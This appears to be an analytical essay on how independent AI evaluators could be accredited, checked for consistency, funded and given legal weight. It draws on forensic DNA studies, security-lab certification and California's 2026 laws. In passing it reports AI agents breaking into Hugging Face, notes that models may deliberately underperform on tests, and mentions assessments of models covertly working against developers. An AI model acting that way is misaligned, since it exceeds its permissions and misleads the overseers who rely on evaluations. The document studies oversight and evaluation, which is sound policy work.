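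In one MIX13 case, NIST set the signal thresholds for all participants, and the results still varied widely. At one locus, 38% of the laboratories that worked out the attacker's profile used a rule for alleles that may be missing, 35% settled on one pair of alleles, 19% left the locus out and 8% allowed for several pairs. As with the GSM8K test, results could still differ because the shared settings didn't cover every choice.

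MIX13 also tested for false matches. Three of the suspects had contributed nothing to the mixtures:

| Mixture | Wrongly included the suspect | Correctly excluded the suspect | Inconclusive or no result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gun grip, three contributors | 1 | 73 | 34 |
| Sexual assault, three contributors | 1 | 90 | 17 |
| Ski mask, four contributors | 74 | 7 | 27 |

In the ski-mask case, 69% of the laboratories wrongly included an innocent suspect. The statistics they attached to this result ranged from 1 in 9 to 1 in 344,000, and a jury might find the second figure very persuasive. If NIST had scored the laboratories against the majority answer, it would have marked the seven correct laboratories as wrong. It could identify the error only because it had made the mixture and knew whose DNA was in it.

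The ski-mask case was much harder than most real ones. NIST had chosen four people whose alleles overlapped so heavily that their mixture could look like it came from only two, and had built the innocent suspect's profile from their alleles. NIST's *MIX13 Interlaboratory Study on DNA Mixture Interpretation* (2018) warns that the results may not reflect error rates in casework, partly because some laboratories skipped the second analyst's review.

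Colleagues in the same laboratory sometimes disagreed too. At one laboratory, ten analysts examined the ski mask under the same protocol. Five called it inconclusive, three excluded the innocent suspect and two included him. At another laboratory, all 25 analysts called it inconclusive, which NIST credited to training and technical leadership.

Laboratories make far fewer errors on routine proficiency tests. Bille, Coble and colleagues (2022), in *Study of CTS DNA Proficiency Tests with Regard to DNA Mixture Interpretation*, quote a draft NIST review that counted 80 false negatives and 18 false positives in 110,408 possible responses to commercial tests, or about one error in 1,100. This is most likely because the routine tests are easier, since laboratories also made few errors on the easy MIX13 cases. A proficiency scheme for AI evaluators would therefore need some very hard items, because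 otherwise nearly all evaluators would pass.

Many laboratories have since adopted software that calculates how well the whole DNA profile fits each explanation of who contributed. The one MIX13 participant that used such a program on the ski mask got the right answer. But users of the same program can still disagree. In a later exercise described in *A Review of Probabilistic Genotyping Systems*, users of LRmix analysed the same mixture and got results from 2.6 × 10³ to 3.2 × 10¹⁴. The review attributes this mainly to human choices, such as the assumed probability that an allele had gone missing. Training seems to help. Slides by Butler (2018), who led the NIST work, cite a European exercise with LRmix in which structured training produced uniform results.

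### Whether a method works and whether somebody used it properly

The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), a group of scientists and engineers that advised the White House, distinguished two kinds of validity in *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts* (2016). A method has *foundational validity* if empirical studies have shown that it is repeatable, reproducible and accurate enough for its intended use. *Validity as applied* requires that the examiner in a particular case can use the method reliably, did so and did not overstate the result.

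Accreditation mainly secures the second kind. Assessors visit one laboratory and review its training records, procedures and case files. Foundational validity depends on studies in which many examiners work on samples with known answers, and a visit to one laboratory cannot provide that evidence. ISO/IEC 17025 requires a laboratory to validate its own methods, but the laboratory usually takes the underlying approach from the rest of its field. In MIX13, for example, 65% of the laboratories calculated their statistics with software from the FBI.

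The ski-mask case illustrates the difference. Many laboratories followed a rule that let them include a suspect and calculate the CPI if every signal at a locus was strong enough. An assessor checking their files might have found every step followed correctly, even though the rule was unsuitable for the ski-mask mixture. A draft of PCAST's report, quoted in CSIDDS's *PCAST report raises questions about validity of forensic sciences in criminal courts* (2016), concluded that subjective analysis of complex mixtures, including with the CPI, lacked foundational validity.

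PCAST also concluded that professional practices cannot substitute for foundational validity. The same would be true of an accredited AI evaluator's hacking test.

### An accredited laboratory that lost its accreditation

Washington, DC opened its Department of Forensic Sciences in 2012, partly in response to a national report that recommended making crime laboratories independent of the police. The law that created the department required it to be accredited. Its accreditor, ANAB, audited the DNA mixture procedures in 2015 and suspended the DNA unit's accreditation over them. Prosecutors hired two outside experts to review 116 cases, according to Police Magazine. In one case, the laboratory had concluded that a defendant's DNA could be on a gun magazine, but an expert found that the data excluded him.

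The firearms unit then made a worse mistake when its examiners decided that two cartridge cases came from the same gun, which falsely linked two killings. An examiner working for prosecutors concluded that they came from different guns. SNA International, a consultancy that the city later hired, agreed and found that the marks clearly differed, according to its *DC Department of Forensic Sciences Laboratory Assessment Report* (2021). The department's own inquiry into the prosecutors' complaint recommended no further action. Prosecutors also had outsiders check 60 of the department's firearms cases, and they reached different conclusions in six, according to Forensic Magazine's *More Problems at DC Forensic Lab*.

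ANAB suspended the whole laboratory's accreditation on 2 April 2021 and withdrew it a month later. The suspension letter, from ANAB's vice president for forensics, cited "credible evidence" that the laboratory had deliberately concealed information from assessors (Sale, 2021). The international standard for accreditation bodies requires an accreditor to start withdrawing accreditation when there is such evidence.

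ANAB acted quickly once it had this evidence, but the evidence came from the prosecutors' experts, even though ANAB had assessed the laboratory in 2020. SNA International later found 33 areas in which the laboratory did not meet accreditation requirements. The digital evidence unit, which had been accredited, did not base its procedures on validated methods and had no records that its staff had completed required training. Assessors depend heavily on what a laboratory shows them, so customers' ability to have results checked elsewhere is an important safeguard.

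The withdrawal stopped work in all five forensic disciplines, even though SNA International thought the DNA and chemistry units could fix their problems within weeks. The chief federal prosecutor in Washington said his office could not pursue many drug cases because it could not prove what the substances were, according to WTOP's *DC crime lab appears to regain partial accreditation* (2023). ANAB issued a new certificate in December 2023, and the fingerprint unit regained its accreditation in January 2025. The city had disbanded the firearms unit in 2021, and Robertson's *Another unit of DC's long-troubled crime lab has been cleared to work* (2025) reported that it was unclear whether the unit would return.

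Old cases have been harder to correct. In 2021 the city promised to retest evidence from the firearms and fingerprint units. Washington City Paper found that the review would cover about 30,000 items, roughly half of which had contributed to criminal charges. Retesting had not begun by May 2023, after prosecutors and public defenders disagreed about how to run it. The defenders wanted to keep the original conclusions from the new examiners. In February 2024 a federal judge denied two men's request for a new trial, according to The Washington Informer. One of them blames his conviction on the laboratory's handling of ballistics evidence.

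A laboratory's loss of accreditation does not show which of its past results were wrong. If an AI evaluator lost its accreditation, regulators would need its transcripts and access to the model checkpoints it tested to find out. They should also plan for the lost testing capacity, because only one or two other laboratories might be accredited for the same test.

### Two approvals for security laboratories

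Common Criteria, published as ISO/IEC 15408, is an international framework for evaluating the security of IT products. A developer writes a "security target", which lists what the product is supposed to protect and against which threats, and pays a laboratory to check it. To do this work, American laboratories need both accreditation to ISO/IEC 17025 from NVLAP, NIST's accreditation programme, and approval from the National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP), which the National Security Agency runs. NIAP reviews the laboratory's report on each product before issuing a certificate.

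A similar system covers cryptographic modules, the hardware or software that encrypts data and protects the keys. NVLAP accredits the laboratories, which test modules against a US standard called FIPS 140-3. Reviewers from NIST and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security check every report and can send it back with questions. US federal agencies that use cryptography to protect sensitive information are legally required to use validated modules.

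Central review helps make laboratories consistent. Reviewers who see everyone's reports can notice when two laboratories interpret a requirement differently, and can publish a ruling for all laboratories to follow. Some cryptographic tests also have exact answers. The tester gives an encryption algorithm a set of inputs, and any correct implementation must produce the same outputs. Such tests have found many errors. In an early survey of 164 modules, the programme reported that laboratories had discovered security flaws in 80 during testing, when developers could still correct them.

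It is much less clear how consistently laboratories find unknown flaws. A security equivalent of MIX13 would have many laboratories examine the same product with known weaknesses, but nobody appears to have published one. In 2006 the US Government Accountability Office found that NIAP lacked performance measures to show how useful its programme was.

Governments have limited how far they rely on one another's certificates. Common Criteria has seven evaluation assurance levels (EALs), which describe how thoroughly a laboratory examines a product. Members of the international recognition arrangement used to accept one another's certificates up to EAL4. Since a revision in 2014, they have generally accepted them only up to EAL2, though recognition can extend to EAL4 if the laboratory used a detailed set of requirements that members developed together. The members evidently trusted results from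 a common method more than each laboratory's deeper but less standardised work.

### Cost, delay and outdated certificates

A Common Criteria evaluation often costs a developer hundreds of thousands of dollars, and the product can be out of date before it ends. Microsoft released Windows 2000 in February 2000 and received its EAL4 certificate in October 2002, a year after releasing Windows XP. The evaluation also assumed that users were well managed and not hostile, which isn't true on the internet, so Microsoft could truthfully advertise the certificate while still patching serious flaws.

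Review can take as long as testing. In recent years, developers of cryptographic modules have often waited more than a year for a certificate after their laboratory submitted its report. The certificate covers a specific version, so fixing a flaw can create a new version that has no certificate. An agency may then have to choose between a validated module with a known weakness and a corrected but unvalidated one.

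Both systems have quicker procedures for small changes, in which the developer explains what it altered and the laboratory retests only the affected parts. These procedures suit conventional software, where engineers can often trace the effects of a change. They are riskier for AI models, because a little extra training on one subject can change a model's behaviour in unrelated areas. But an AI developer that updates its model every month could not wait a year for a full review. Kalkar and colleagues argue that verification should continue after deployment and should draw on incident reports.

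### Flaws that many evaluations missed

Security evaluators cannot prove that a product has no vulnerabilities, just as AI evaluators cannot prove that a model lacks a capability. Under Common Criteria, security evaluators instead judge how strong an attacker the product can resist. They score each attack on the time, expertise, inside knowledge, access and equipment it requires. For example, an attack that takes an expert three weeks might score 4 points for time, 6 for expertise, 1 for access, and none for knowledge or equipment. The total of 11 is above the 10 points needed to show resistance to "basic" attackers, so the product could still be certified at that level, but not at the next, which requires 14.

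An accredited evaluator can still miss a flaw by not thinking of the attack that would expose it. In 2024 the French security company NinjaLab announced a flaw in the cryptographic software on Infineon chips that let an attacker with physical access and special equipment extract a secret key. According to NinjaLab, the flaw had gone unnoticed for 14 years and through about 80 Common Criteria evaluations at the highest levels.

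If each evaluation had independently had a 5% chance of finding the flaw, the chance of all 80 missing it would have been 0.95⁸⁰, or less than 2%. Either the flaw was extremely hard to find or the evaluations were not independent. The second explanation is quite plausible, because laboratories looked for similar attacks on related products and could reuse earlier results. The 80 clean reports may therefore have provided only as much evidence as a few independent searches. AI evaluators that use the same elicitation methods could likewise all miss the same dangerous capability.

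### What AI testing could borrow

For AI testing, the most useful feature of the security schemes is the combination of a second approval and report review. An accreditation body could check an evaluator's staff, records and software, while a government institute with experience of testing models reviewed the evaluator's reports and ruled on disputed methods. The delays in cryptographic validation suggest that the institute would need enough reviewers and a deadline. The US government's AI testing center has a small budget and might not be able to review every report on every major model.

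AI evaluators could also adapt the scoring of attacks to describe how much effort they put into eliciting a capability. They might report that two experienced engineers spent 80 hours and $20,000 of computing power trying to elicit a hacking skill, but could not train the model further. A regulator could then compare that effort with the resources of a criminal group or a foreign government. The scale would need new categories and regular revision, because better tools can quickly reduce the time and money a method requires.

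Only parts of an AI evaluation can be checked against exact answers, as cryptographic tests are. A laboratory can check its scoring code against fixed transcripts, but nobody knows in advance the highest score a new model could achieve, and a model, unlike an encryption chip, may deliberately underperform in tests. Letting the developer define the claim, as in a security target, would also poorly suit laws on dangerous capabilities, because the developer could exclude the threats that worried the regulator most.

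Security testing also suggests a different way to handle disagreement. If nine laboratories find no flaw in a chip and a tenth demonstrates one, the chip has a flaw, and nobody averages the ten reports. A regulator could treat dangerous capabilities the same way and act on the highest score that an evaluator obtained honestly and others could confirm from its records. The lower scores would still help show how much skill and effort it takes to bring the capability out.

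## Who pays and selects evaluators, and who controls publication

Most AI evaluations get no second check comparable to the government review of IT security laboratories' reports. The developer usually chooses the evaluator and decides what the evaluator can see. It may also pay for the work or limit what the evaluator publishes. Kalkar and colleagues point out that the developer controls the terms whether it invites or hires the evaluator.

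### Biased findings from competent tests

A developer can lower its model's score considerably by choosing among honest evaluators. Suppose different evaluators' scores for a model on a hacking test would average 50%, with a standard deviation of 5 points because their usual harnesses differ. A developer that picks one of four evaluators at random can expect a score of 50%. If it hires the one it knows tends to give the lowest scores, it can expect about 45%, because the lowest of four such scores is on average about one standard deviation below the mean. An accreditation assessor examining the chosen evaluator might find nothing to correct.

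Control over publication has a similar effect. If a developer commissions ten reviews and allows only the seven reassuring ones to appear, every published report may be accurate, but readers will still get too favourable a picture.

Evaluators may also hold back because they want to be invited again. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator, has heard evaluators say they "have to be careful" for this reason, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*.

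The best-documented example is an investigation of OpenAI by researchers from METR and Redwood Research, after the company's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data sets, in July 2026. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reports that a planned two-day visit to OpenAI became six days over three visits, and that the investigators received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit. OpenAI redacted nonpublic information from the investigators' report. The investigators also changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments.

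METR and Redwood stood by their findings and said they had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. But they also said that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report. METR does not accept fees from AI companies, so payment does not explain its caution. The motive was also partly public-spirited, since a harsher report might have led developers not to allow an outside investigation of the next incident.

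### The September pledges and the terms that followed

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to letting outside evaluators work inside it with access like an employee's. He said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access", and OpenAI said assessors should have "editorial independence". Both companies then signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary document that contains a promise of independent evaluation but no explanation of how it should work.

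Anthropic's first announced partner was the consulting firm Accenture, through its AI business, Faculty. NPR found that Accenture also works with another part of Anthropic to promote Anthropic's AI tools to businesses. The two companies' press releases did not address the potential conflict of interest. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company or depend on it financially. Accenture is probably too large to depend on Anthropic, but it still has a commercial reason to keep Anthropic happy.

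The companies' first negotiating positions were less generous than their pledges. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that, as of 5 October, both companies were still seeking strict control over publication because they feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it already knew decided what to conclude and publish. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information but was not asking to approve the full text of reports.

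Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes the terms Anthropic announced on 15 October. OpenAI named four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* sets out what each will do. The table summarises the arrangements.

| Evaluator | Work and access | Publication |
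|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff with access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors, but not to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | No approval needed. Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR can question publicly |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Review of the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in a risk report | Needs Anthropic's approval |
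| Faculty at Anthropic | Model evaluations and adversarial testing, with details unsettled in October | Anthropic reserves the right to approve reports by new evaluators |
| METR at OpenAI | Alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | After OpenAI redacts confidential information |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could covertly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would detect it | After OpenAI redacts confidential information |
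| Transluce at OpenAI | Gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests | After OpenAI redacts confidential information |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Analysis of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers | After OpenAI redacts confidential information |

OpenAI's assessors can see source code, model checkpoints and monitoring systems where their work requires it, far more than most outside evaluators can, but they still have less access than employees. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Apollo's assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee it has not approved in advance. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to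 other employees, that no standards exist for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the assessors' teams. OpenAI also acknowledged that METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed. Mother Jones' parent company is suing OpenAI, but the limits the article describes come largely from the companies' own announcements. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), welcomed the choice of assessors and OpenAI's voluntary decision to admit them, but concluded that the programme did not meet Altman's pledge. His conclusion seems right based on the published terms.

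### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the beginning of October, OpenAI fired three employees who worked on safety: Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack. He says OpenAI told him it was firing him over how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes OpenAI actually fired him because he had warned for months that it was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

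Balesni says OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Wang said the firings signalled to the remaining staff that they could be next if they raised concerns or worked closely with outside groups.

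OpenAI's research leaders gave a different account in a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. They said a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information, and described a "significant breach of trust" that went beyond what the three researchers had discussed in their public letter. They also said the firings had nothing to do with raising safety concerns, and that OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for doing so.

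OpenAI declined to give details, so outsiders cannot tell which account is correct. The three also feared that the company would use the dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR. Six weeks later OpenAI did sign an agreement with METR, though a narrower one than METR wanted. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, employees may now be more careful about what they tell an evaluator. An embedded evaluator relies on employees to point out what the official documents omit, and it cannot easily tell how much they are withholding.

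### How far the comparison with credit ratings holds

Critics of developer-funded evaluation often compare it with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid government-designated agencies to rate mortgage-backed securities. A bank that did not get the top rating from one agency could go to another, so agencies had a reason to be lenient. Investors relied on the ratings, and when the housing market collapsed, many top-rated securities lost their value.

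AI developers can shop for evaluators in much the same way, especially if a law requires an evaluation but lets the developer choose who does it. Evaluators may be in an even weaker position than the agencies were, because only a handful of companies build the most advanced models, and an evaluator that offends one could lose a large share of its potential work. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power".

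The comparison is weaker for checking results. A credit rating was a forecast, and the surest way to test it was to wait to see whether borrowers paid. But a second laboratory could check a model's hacking score within weeks if it had the same checkpoint and tasks.

The imaginary cyber laboratory's score had a standard uncertainty of 2.4 points. If a second laboratory's score were equally uncertain, the difference between the two scores would have a standard uncertainty of about 3.4 points. If the first laboratory had reported a score 15 points too low to please its customer, a single retest would almost certainly expose this, because the expected gap is more than four times its standard uncertainty. If the score were only 5 points too low, the expected gap would be about 1.5 times its standard uncertainty and could easily be mistaken for chance variation, even though 5 points might be enough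 to keep the model below a legal threshold.

A consistent bias of 5 points would be detectable after retests of ten models, when the average gap would be nearly five times its uncertainty if errors were independent across models and the second laboratory was unbiased. A regulator would therefore need to keep a record of retests for each evaluator.

Retesting requires the developer to give a second laboratory access, which it can usually refuse. It is also of little use for the parts of an embedded assessment that depend on interviews and judgement. If METR concludes that a company's monitoring is adequate, another laboratory has no score to reproduce, and the conclusion is more like a credit rating than a test result.

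Accenture's position is closer to that of Arthur Andersen, the auditor of the energy company Enron. According to *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025), Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from Enron while auditing its accounts, and ignored signs of fraud. American law now bars financial auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit. Kalkar and colleagues want a similar rule to stop AI evaluators from selling advice or repairs to the developers they evaluate. Nothing suggests that Accenture's other business has affected Faculty's findings, but with such a rule readers would not have to wonder whether it had.

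### Evaluators who refuse payment

An evaluator that takes no money from developers has no fee to lose by publishing bad news, and METR has shown that it is willing to publish it. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim that catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low. METR was criticising Anthropic's argument, not finding that the risk was high.

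An evaluator that refuses fees from AI companies can still have reasons to stay on good terms with them. METR discloses that it gets access to unreleased models and some free computing power, and that both encourage a "cordial relationship" with AI companies. It shares a research centre with some of the companies' employees, and some of its staff have close personal relationships with people there. Developers also still decide whether to give METR access.

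The main drawback for evaluators that refuse fees is that they need another source of funding. Koivula and Tlaie describe philanthropic funding as unpredictable and too small to support the whole field. These evaluators may therefore have to choose between running fewer tests and depending on a few donors.

### A levy and a separate administrator

Kalkar and colleagues propose that developers pay into a compulsory fund. An administrator that neither developers nor evaluators help govern would choose and pay an evaluator for each job. Evaluators would bid by submitting a plan of the tests they would run and the access they needed. A developer could object to an evaluator with a documented conflict of interest or a lack of qualifications, but could not pick a more lenient one. The administrator would pay for completed stages of work, and would not pay more for a favourable result or for finding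 more failures.

This would stop developers from choosing their evaluators and remove evaluators' incentive to please a paying customer. The fund would also keep a reserve for repeat tests, which neither the developer nor the original evaluator could veto, making retesting a practical check on evaluators' scores. A developer could still be slow to provide access, so the proposal includes a separate authority to settle disputes over access.

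Parts of this have precedents. American companies must pay fees to support the board that oversees their auditors, and drug companies pay fees towards the government's review of their products. Voluntary funds are easier to start but less secure. Meta, for example, put $130 million into a trust for the board that hears appeals against its content decisions, but the board depends on Meta to keep adding money.

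Koivula and Tlaie suggested in 2025 that each leading developer contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. At the spending levels they cite, each company would contribute about $10 million to $50 million. Even the smallest contribution would match the annual budget of the US government's testing center. Jefferson Public Radio reports that Anthropic has endorsed the idea of pooled funding.

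Funding is probably easier to find than a good administrator. A compulsory levy needs legislation, but the administrator needs enough expertise to tell a good testing plan from a bad one. The administrator would also gain much of the power that developers have now. Evaluators might propose whatever tests its committee liked, and a poor choice of evaluator could affect every developer at once.

### Several evaluators with equal access

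In September 2026, more than 200 researchers signed a letter calling for standards for independent evaluation. They suggested that developers admit several evaluation groups and give each the same access as the company's own safety employees. Developers would then gain less from choosing a lenient evaluator, because another group could contradict its findings. Using several groups would also reduce the damage from any one group's blind spots.

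OpenAI has admitted four groups, but they mostly have different jobs. Apollo Research won't repeat METR's assessment of the training run, for example, so having more groups adds coverage but doesn't do much to check any single finding. Anthropic's evaluators have different levels of access, which makes it hard for SecureBio and METR to check each other's work.

Equal access requires a developer to supervise more outsiders and accept a greater risk of leaks. Companies and evaluators discussed barring people embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. That would protect trade secrets, but it would also shrink an already small pool of evaluators and make each more dependent on a single company.

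### Full editorial control

The letter also asked for evaluators to have full editorial control over their findings, which would stop a developer from suppressing a report or softening its wording. Evaluators could still soften the wording themselves to protect future access, as METR and Redwood's account of the Hugging Face report illustrates.

Developers have legitimate reasons to want some control over publication. A report could reveal a trade secret or explain how to get past a safeguard, and a company that cannot prevent this may refuse to admit evaluators. But the same fact can be both commercially sensitive and essential to judging a risk. For example, the amount of computing power a developer spends on monitoring its agents might interest a competitor and also show that the monitoring is inadequate.

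Anthropic's terms for METR are a reasonable compromise, because METR can tell readers that it disagrees with a redaction without revealing the redacted text. Readers still cannot judge who is right, but an oversight body could if it received the complete report, as Kalkar and colleagues propose. Evaluators can also help readers by publishing successive versions of a review, which takes very little work and shows where they changed their minds. METR (2026), for example, released both its original review of the Anthropic risk report and a version updated for Anthropic's expected revisions, with an appendix on the differences.

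### Evaluators' own convictions

Some people worry that evaluators will be too harsh. Many evaluators entered the field because they think advanced AI could be catastrophic, and this may influence which tests they choose, when they stop looking for a dangerous capability, and which result they present first. An evaluator funded by donors who share those fears may also find that alarming reports attract more support.

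Kalkar and colleagues write that evaluators and developers' employees often belong to the same social circles and think about AI risk in similar ways, which could produce a "monoculture". These shared beliefs could make findings too harsh in some areas and too lenient in others. For example, evaluators might exaggerate the danger of an AI takeover, but trust their friends' safety work too readily and overlook more ordinary harms, such as unfair decisions about job applicants.

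There is little direct evidence of how much researchers' convictions affect their findings. Researchers worried about catastrophe sometimes report good news. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, for example, told NPR there was "pretty strong evidence" that current AI systems do not game their tasks in pursuit of long-term goals. Somebody determined to find danger would probably not say this, though one statement cannot rule out bias in other reports.

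Rules about money do not address this problem, because an evaluator that sells its shares in a developer still has the same beliefs. Excluding everyone with firm views on AI risk would leave few people who know how to do the tests. Kalkar and colleagues have their own interests here. One of them, Rumman Chowdhury, runs an AI evaluation company, and their paper argues for extending independent evaluation to many more everyday uses of AI.

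A better approach is to limit how much an evaluator's beliefs can affect the result. Evaluators can pre-register their tests and criteria and report later exploratory findings separately. A regulator could also have two evaluators, one who expects the model to be dangerous and one who doesn't, agree on a test in advance. If both accept that a model must complete 50 of 100 tasks to count as dangerous, neither can easily change the threshold after the model completes 48.

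## Legal weight of evaluators' findings in the United States

An advance agreement between two evaluators on a threshold does not bind a court. The legal force of a score depends on the statute that refers to it and on the ordinary rules of evidence. No American law appears to restrict a model automatically because of its test score, the way the hypothetical 50% law would. State laws have so far focused on who may evaluate AI systems and mostly left courts to decide how much weight to give the findings.

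### Five possible effects of a finding

The table lists the effects a finding could have, from weakest to strongest.

| Legal effect | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Admissible opinion | The evaluator may testify, and the judge or jury may reject the testimony | Any lawsuit, without a special law |
| Relevant evidence | A statute says that the evaluation bears on the case | California's SB 813 |
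| Rebuttable presumption | The court assumes, for example, that the developer was careful unless the other side shows otherwise | An early version of SB 813 |
| Condition of a licence | An official can refuse or withdraw permission to release a model without a satisfactory finding | No enacted US law for AI models |
| Automatic trigger | The finding itself starts a legal duty | The invented 50% law |

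A statute that declares an evaluation relevant adds little, because most capability scores would already be relevant under Federal Rule of Evidence 401. Under that rule, evidence is relevant if it makes a fact that matters to the case even slightly more or less probable.

Some presumptions are much stronger than others. Under Federal Rule of Evidence 301, an ordinary presumption only obliges the other side to produce some evidence against it. California also has a stronger type, which obliges the other side to prove that the presumed fact is false. If a law presumed that a developer with a good evaluation had been careful, a second evaluator's contrary score might defeat the weaker type of presumption. Under the stronger type, a person harmed by the model would have to prove that the developer had been careless despite the first score.

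Measurement errors do more damage when a score has a stronger legal effect. A jury can hear why a score is faulty, but a legal consequence triggered automatically by the score would take effect before anyone had disputed it.

A law can require a developer to pay for an audit every year without attaching any consequence to what the auditor finds.

### California's voluntary designation

As California's legislators rewrote SB 813, they reduced the legal weight it would give evaluators' findings. In March 2025, the bill would have given developers civil immunity for harm from models that a designated private body had certified (California Senate Judiciary Committee, *SB 813 (McNerney)*, 2025). By May, it offered them only a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care (California Senate Appropriations Committee, *SB 813 (McNerney)*, 2025). A later version would have required a state commission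 to write a "minimum compliance standard" and an "advanced safety standard", according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The law that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026 contains none of these provisions.

The final text, in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), directs the state's Government Operations Agency to designate IVOs that have shown expertise in assessing AI risks and in choosing metrics and methods. Applicants must describe the benchmarks and methods they propose to use. The agency must consider whether applicants have enough technical staff, manage conflicts of interest and can reach conclusions free from the control of the company they assess.

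Designation is voluntary, and developers do not have to hire an IVO. An IVO may accept payment at market rates from the company it assesses, as long as the payment does not depend on the result. The law therefore permits the kind of contract that Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan described to Jefferson Public Radio as a possible conflict of interest.

Under the provision on lawsuits, the fact that an audit followed a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm from an AI system. A law firm writing on Mondaq says the exact meaning is unclear but suggests that courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor.

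This provision covers the fact of the audit but not its findings. A developer could present the audit as a sign of care, and the plaintiff could reply that the auditor had warned about the danger that caused the harm. The agency must identify standards before any audit can follow one, so the provision probably has no effect on audits that developers have already commissioned.

The law's fit with capability tests is uncertain. It defines a "covered AI audit" as one that assesses the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. Checking whether a developer reviews each model before release clearly fits this definition. Measuring how often a model completes hacking tasks fits less well, even though an IVO must be able to choose suitable metrics.

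SB 813 does not mention ISO/IEC 17025 or proficiency testing, and it does not require evaluators to agree, but the agency could add all three requirements through its own criteria. It must consider existing national and international standards when setting those criteria, and revise them as practice develops. It must also write procedures for suspending an IVO whose conduct raises reasonable doubts about its competence, and repeated failures in proficiency tests would be good evidence for such doubts.

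The software industry group BSA objected that the law could favour particular benchmarks and methods too early. It also feared that companies would feel they needed a state-designated IVO even when another check would suit them better. The first objection is a good reason to avoid writing one benchmark into law. It is a weaker argument against comparing evaluators' results, because comparisons would help show which methods deserve official support.

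### Registration of California's auditors

AB 1405, which Newsom signed the same day, creates a public register of AI auditors. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) lists it as Chapter 178 of the year's statutes. According to Mondaq, nobody may offer or conduct a covered AI audit in California without registering from 1 January 2029.

Auditors must list any certifications or accreditations they have and provide an operating procedure that refers to applicable standards, including those from ISO and NIST. This gives customers useful information, but the law does not appear to require accreditation, proficiency testing or agreement with other auditors.

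The independence rules are more demanding. An auditor may not review its own earlier work or take on an audit if a financial or other interest could reasonably be expected to impair its objectivity. It also may not assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, had material responsibility at the audited company for the subject of the audit.

Auditors must state the audit's scope, results and limitations in each report, and keep reports and supporting documents for at least ten years. These records could help a court find out why two scores conflict, just as the logs helped explain the conflict over Singapore's arithmetic score. These duties apply to covered audits, so they may not apply to an evaluator that only measures capabilities.

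The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which Newsom signed on 18 September, brought forward the work on both laws. The agency must publish the application requirements, procedures and criteria for IVOs by 1 May 2027, eight months before the deadline in SB 813. By 1 December 2027 it must complete the work under section 11549.82(a) of the Government Code, which Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* identifies as the auditor registry. Mondaq's summary gives both May and December as the registry's deadline, but the order supports December.

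### The November recommendations

The same order asked for recommendations on stronger laws. On 18 November the state released a report that the Government Operations Agency prepared in consultation with the state's emergency services office and four outside experts. The report proposes that the state set baseline standards and that developers undergo independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

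California would license IVOs and could revoke the licence of any that lacked independence or technical expertise, CalMatters reports. The state would also consider assigning evaluators to jobs itself. Rif Saurous of METR told a state Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies so the companies keep working with them. State assignment would ease this pressure, although two assigned evaluators could still use different harnesses and get different scores.

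The plan for writing tests could make such disagreements common. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, drawing on Anadolu Agency's coverage, reports that licensed IVOs would turn the state's standards into testing procedures. If each IVO wrote its own procedure, two could properly apply the same standard and reach opposite conclusions about the same model. The IVOs would have to give regulators their unredacted findings, which would at least let officials see how the procedures differed.

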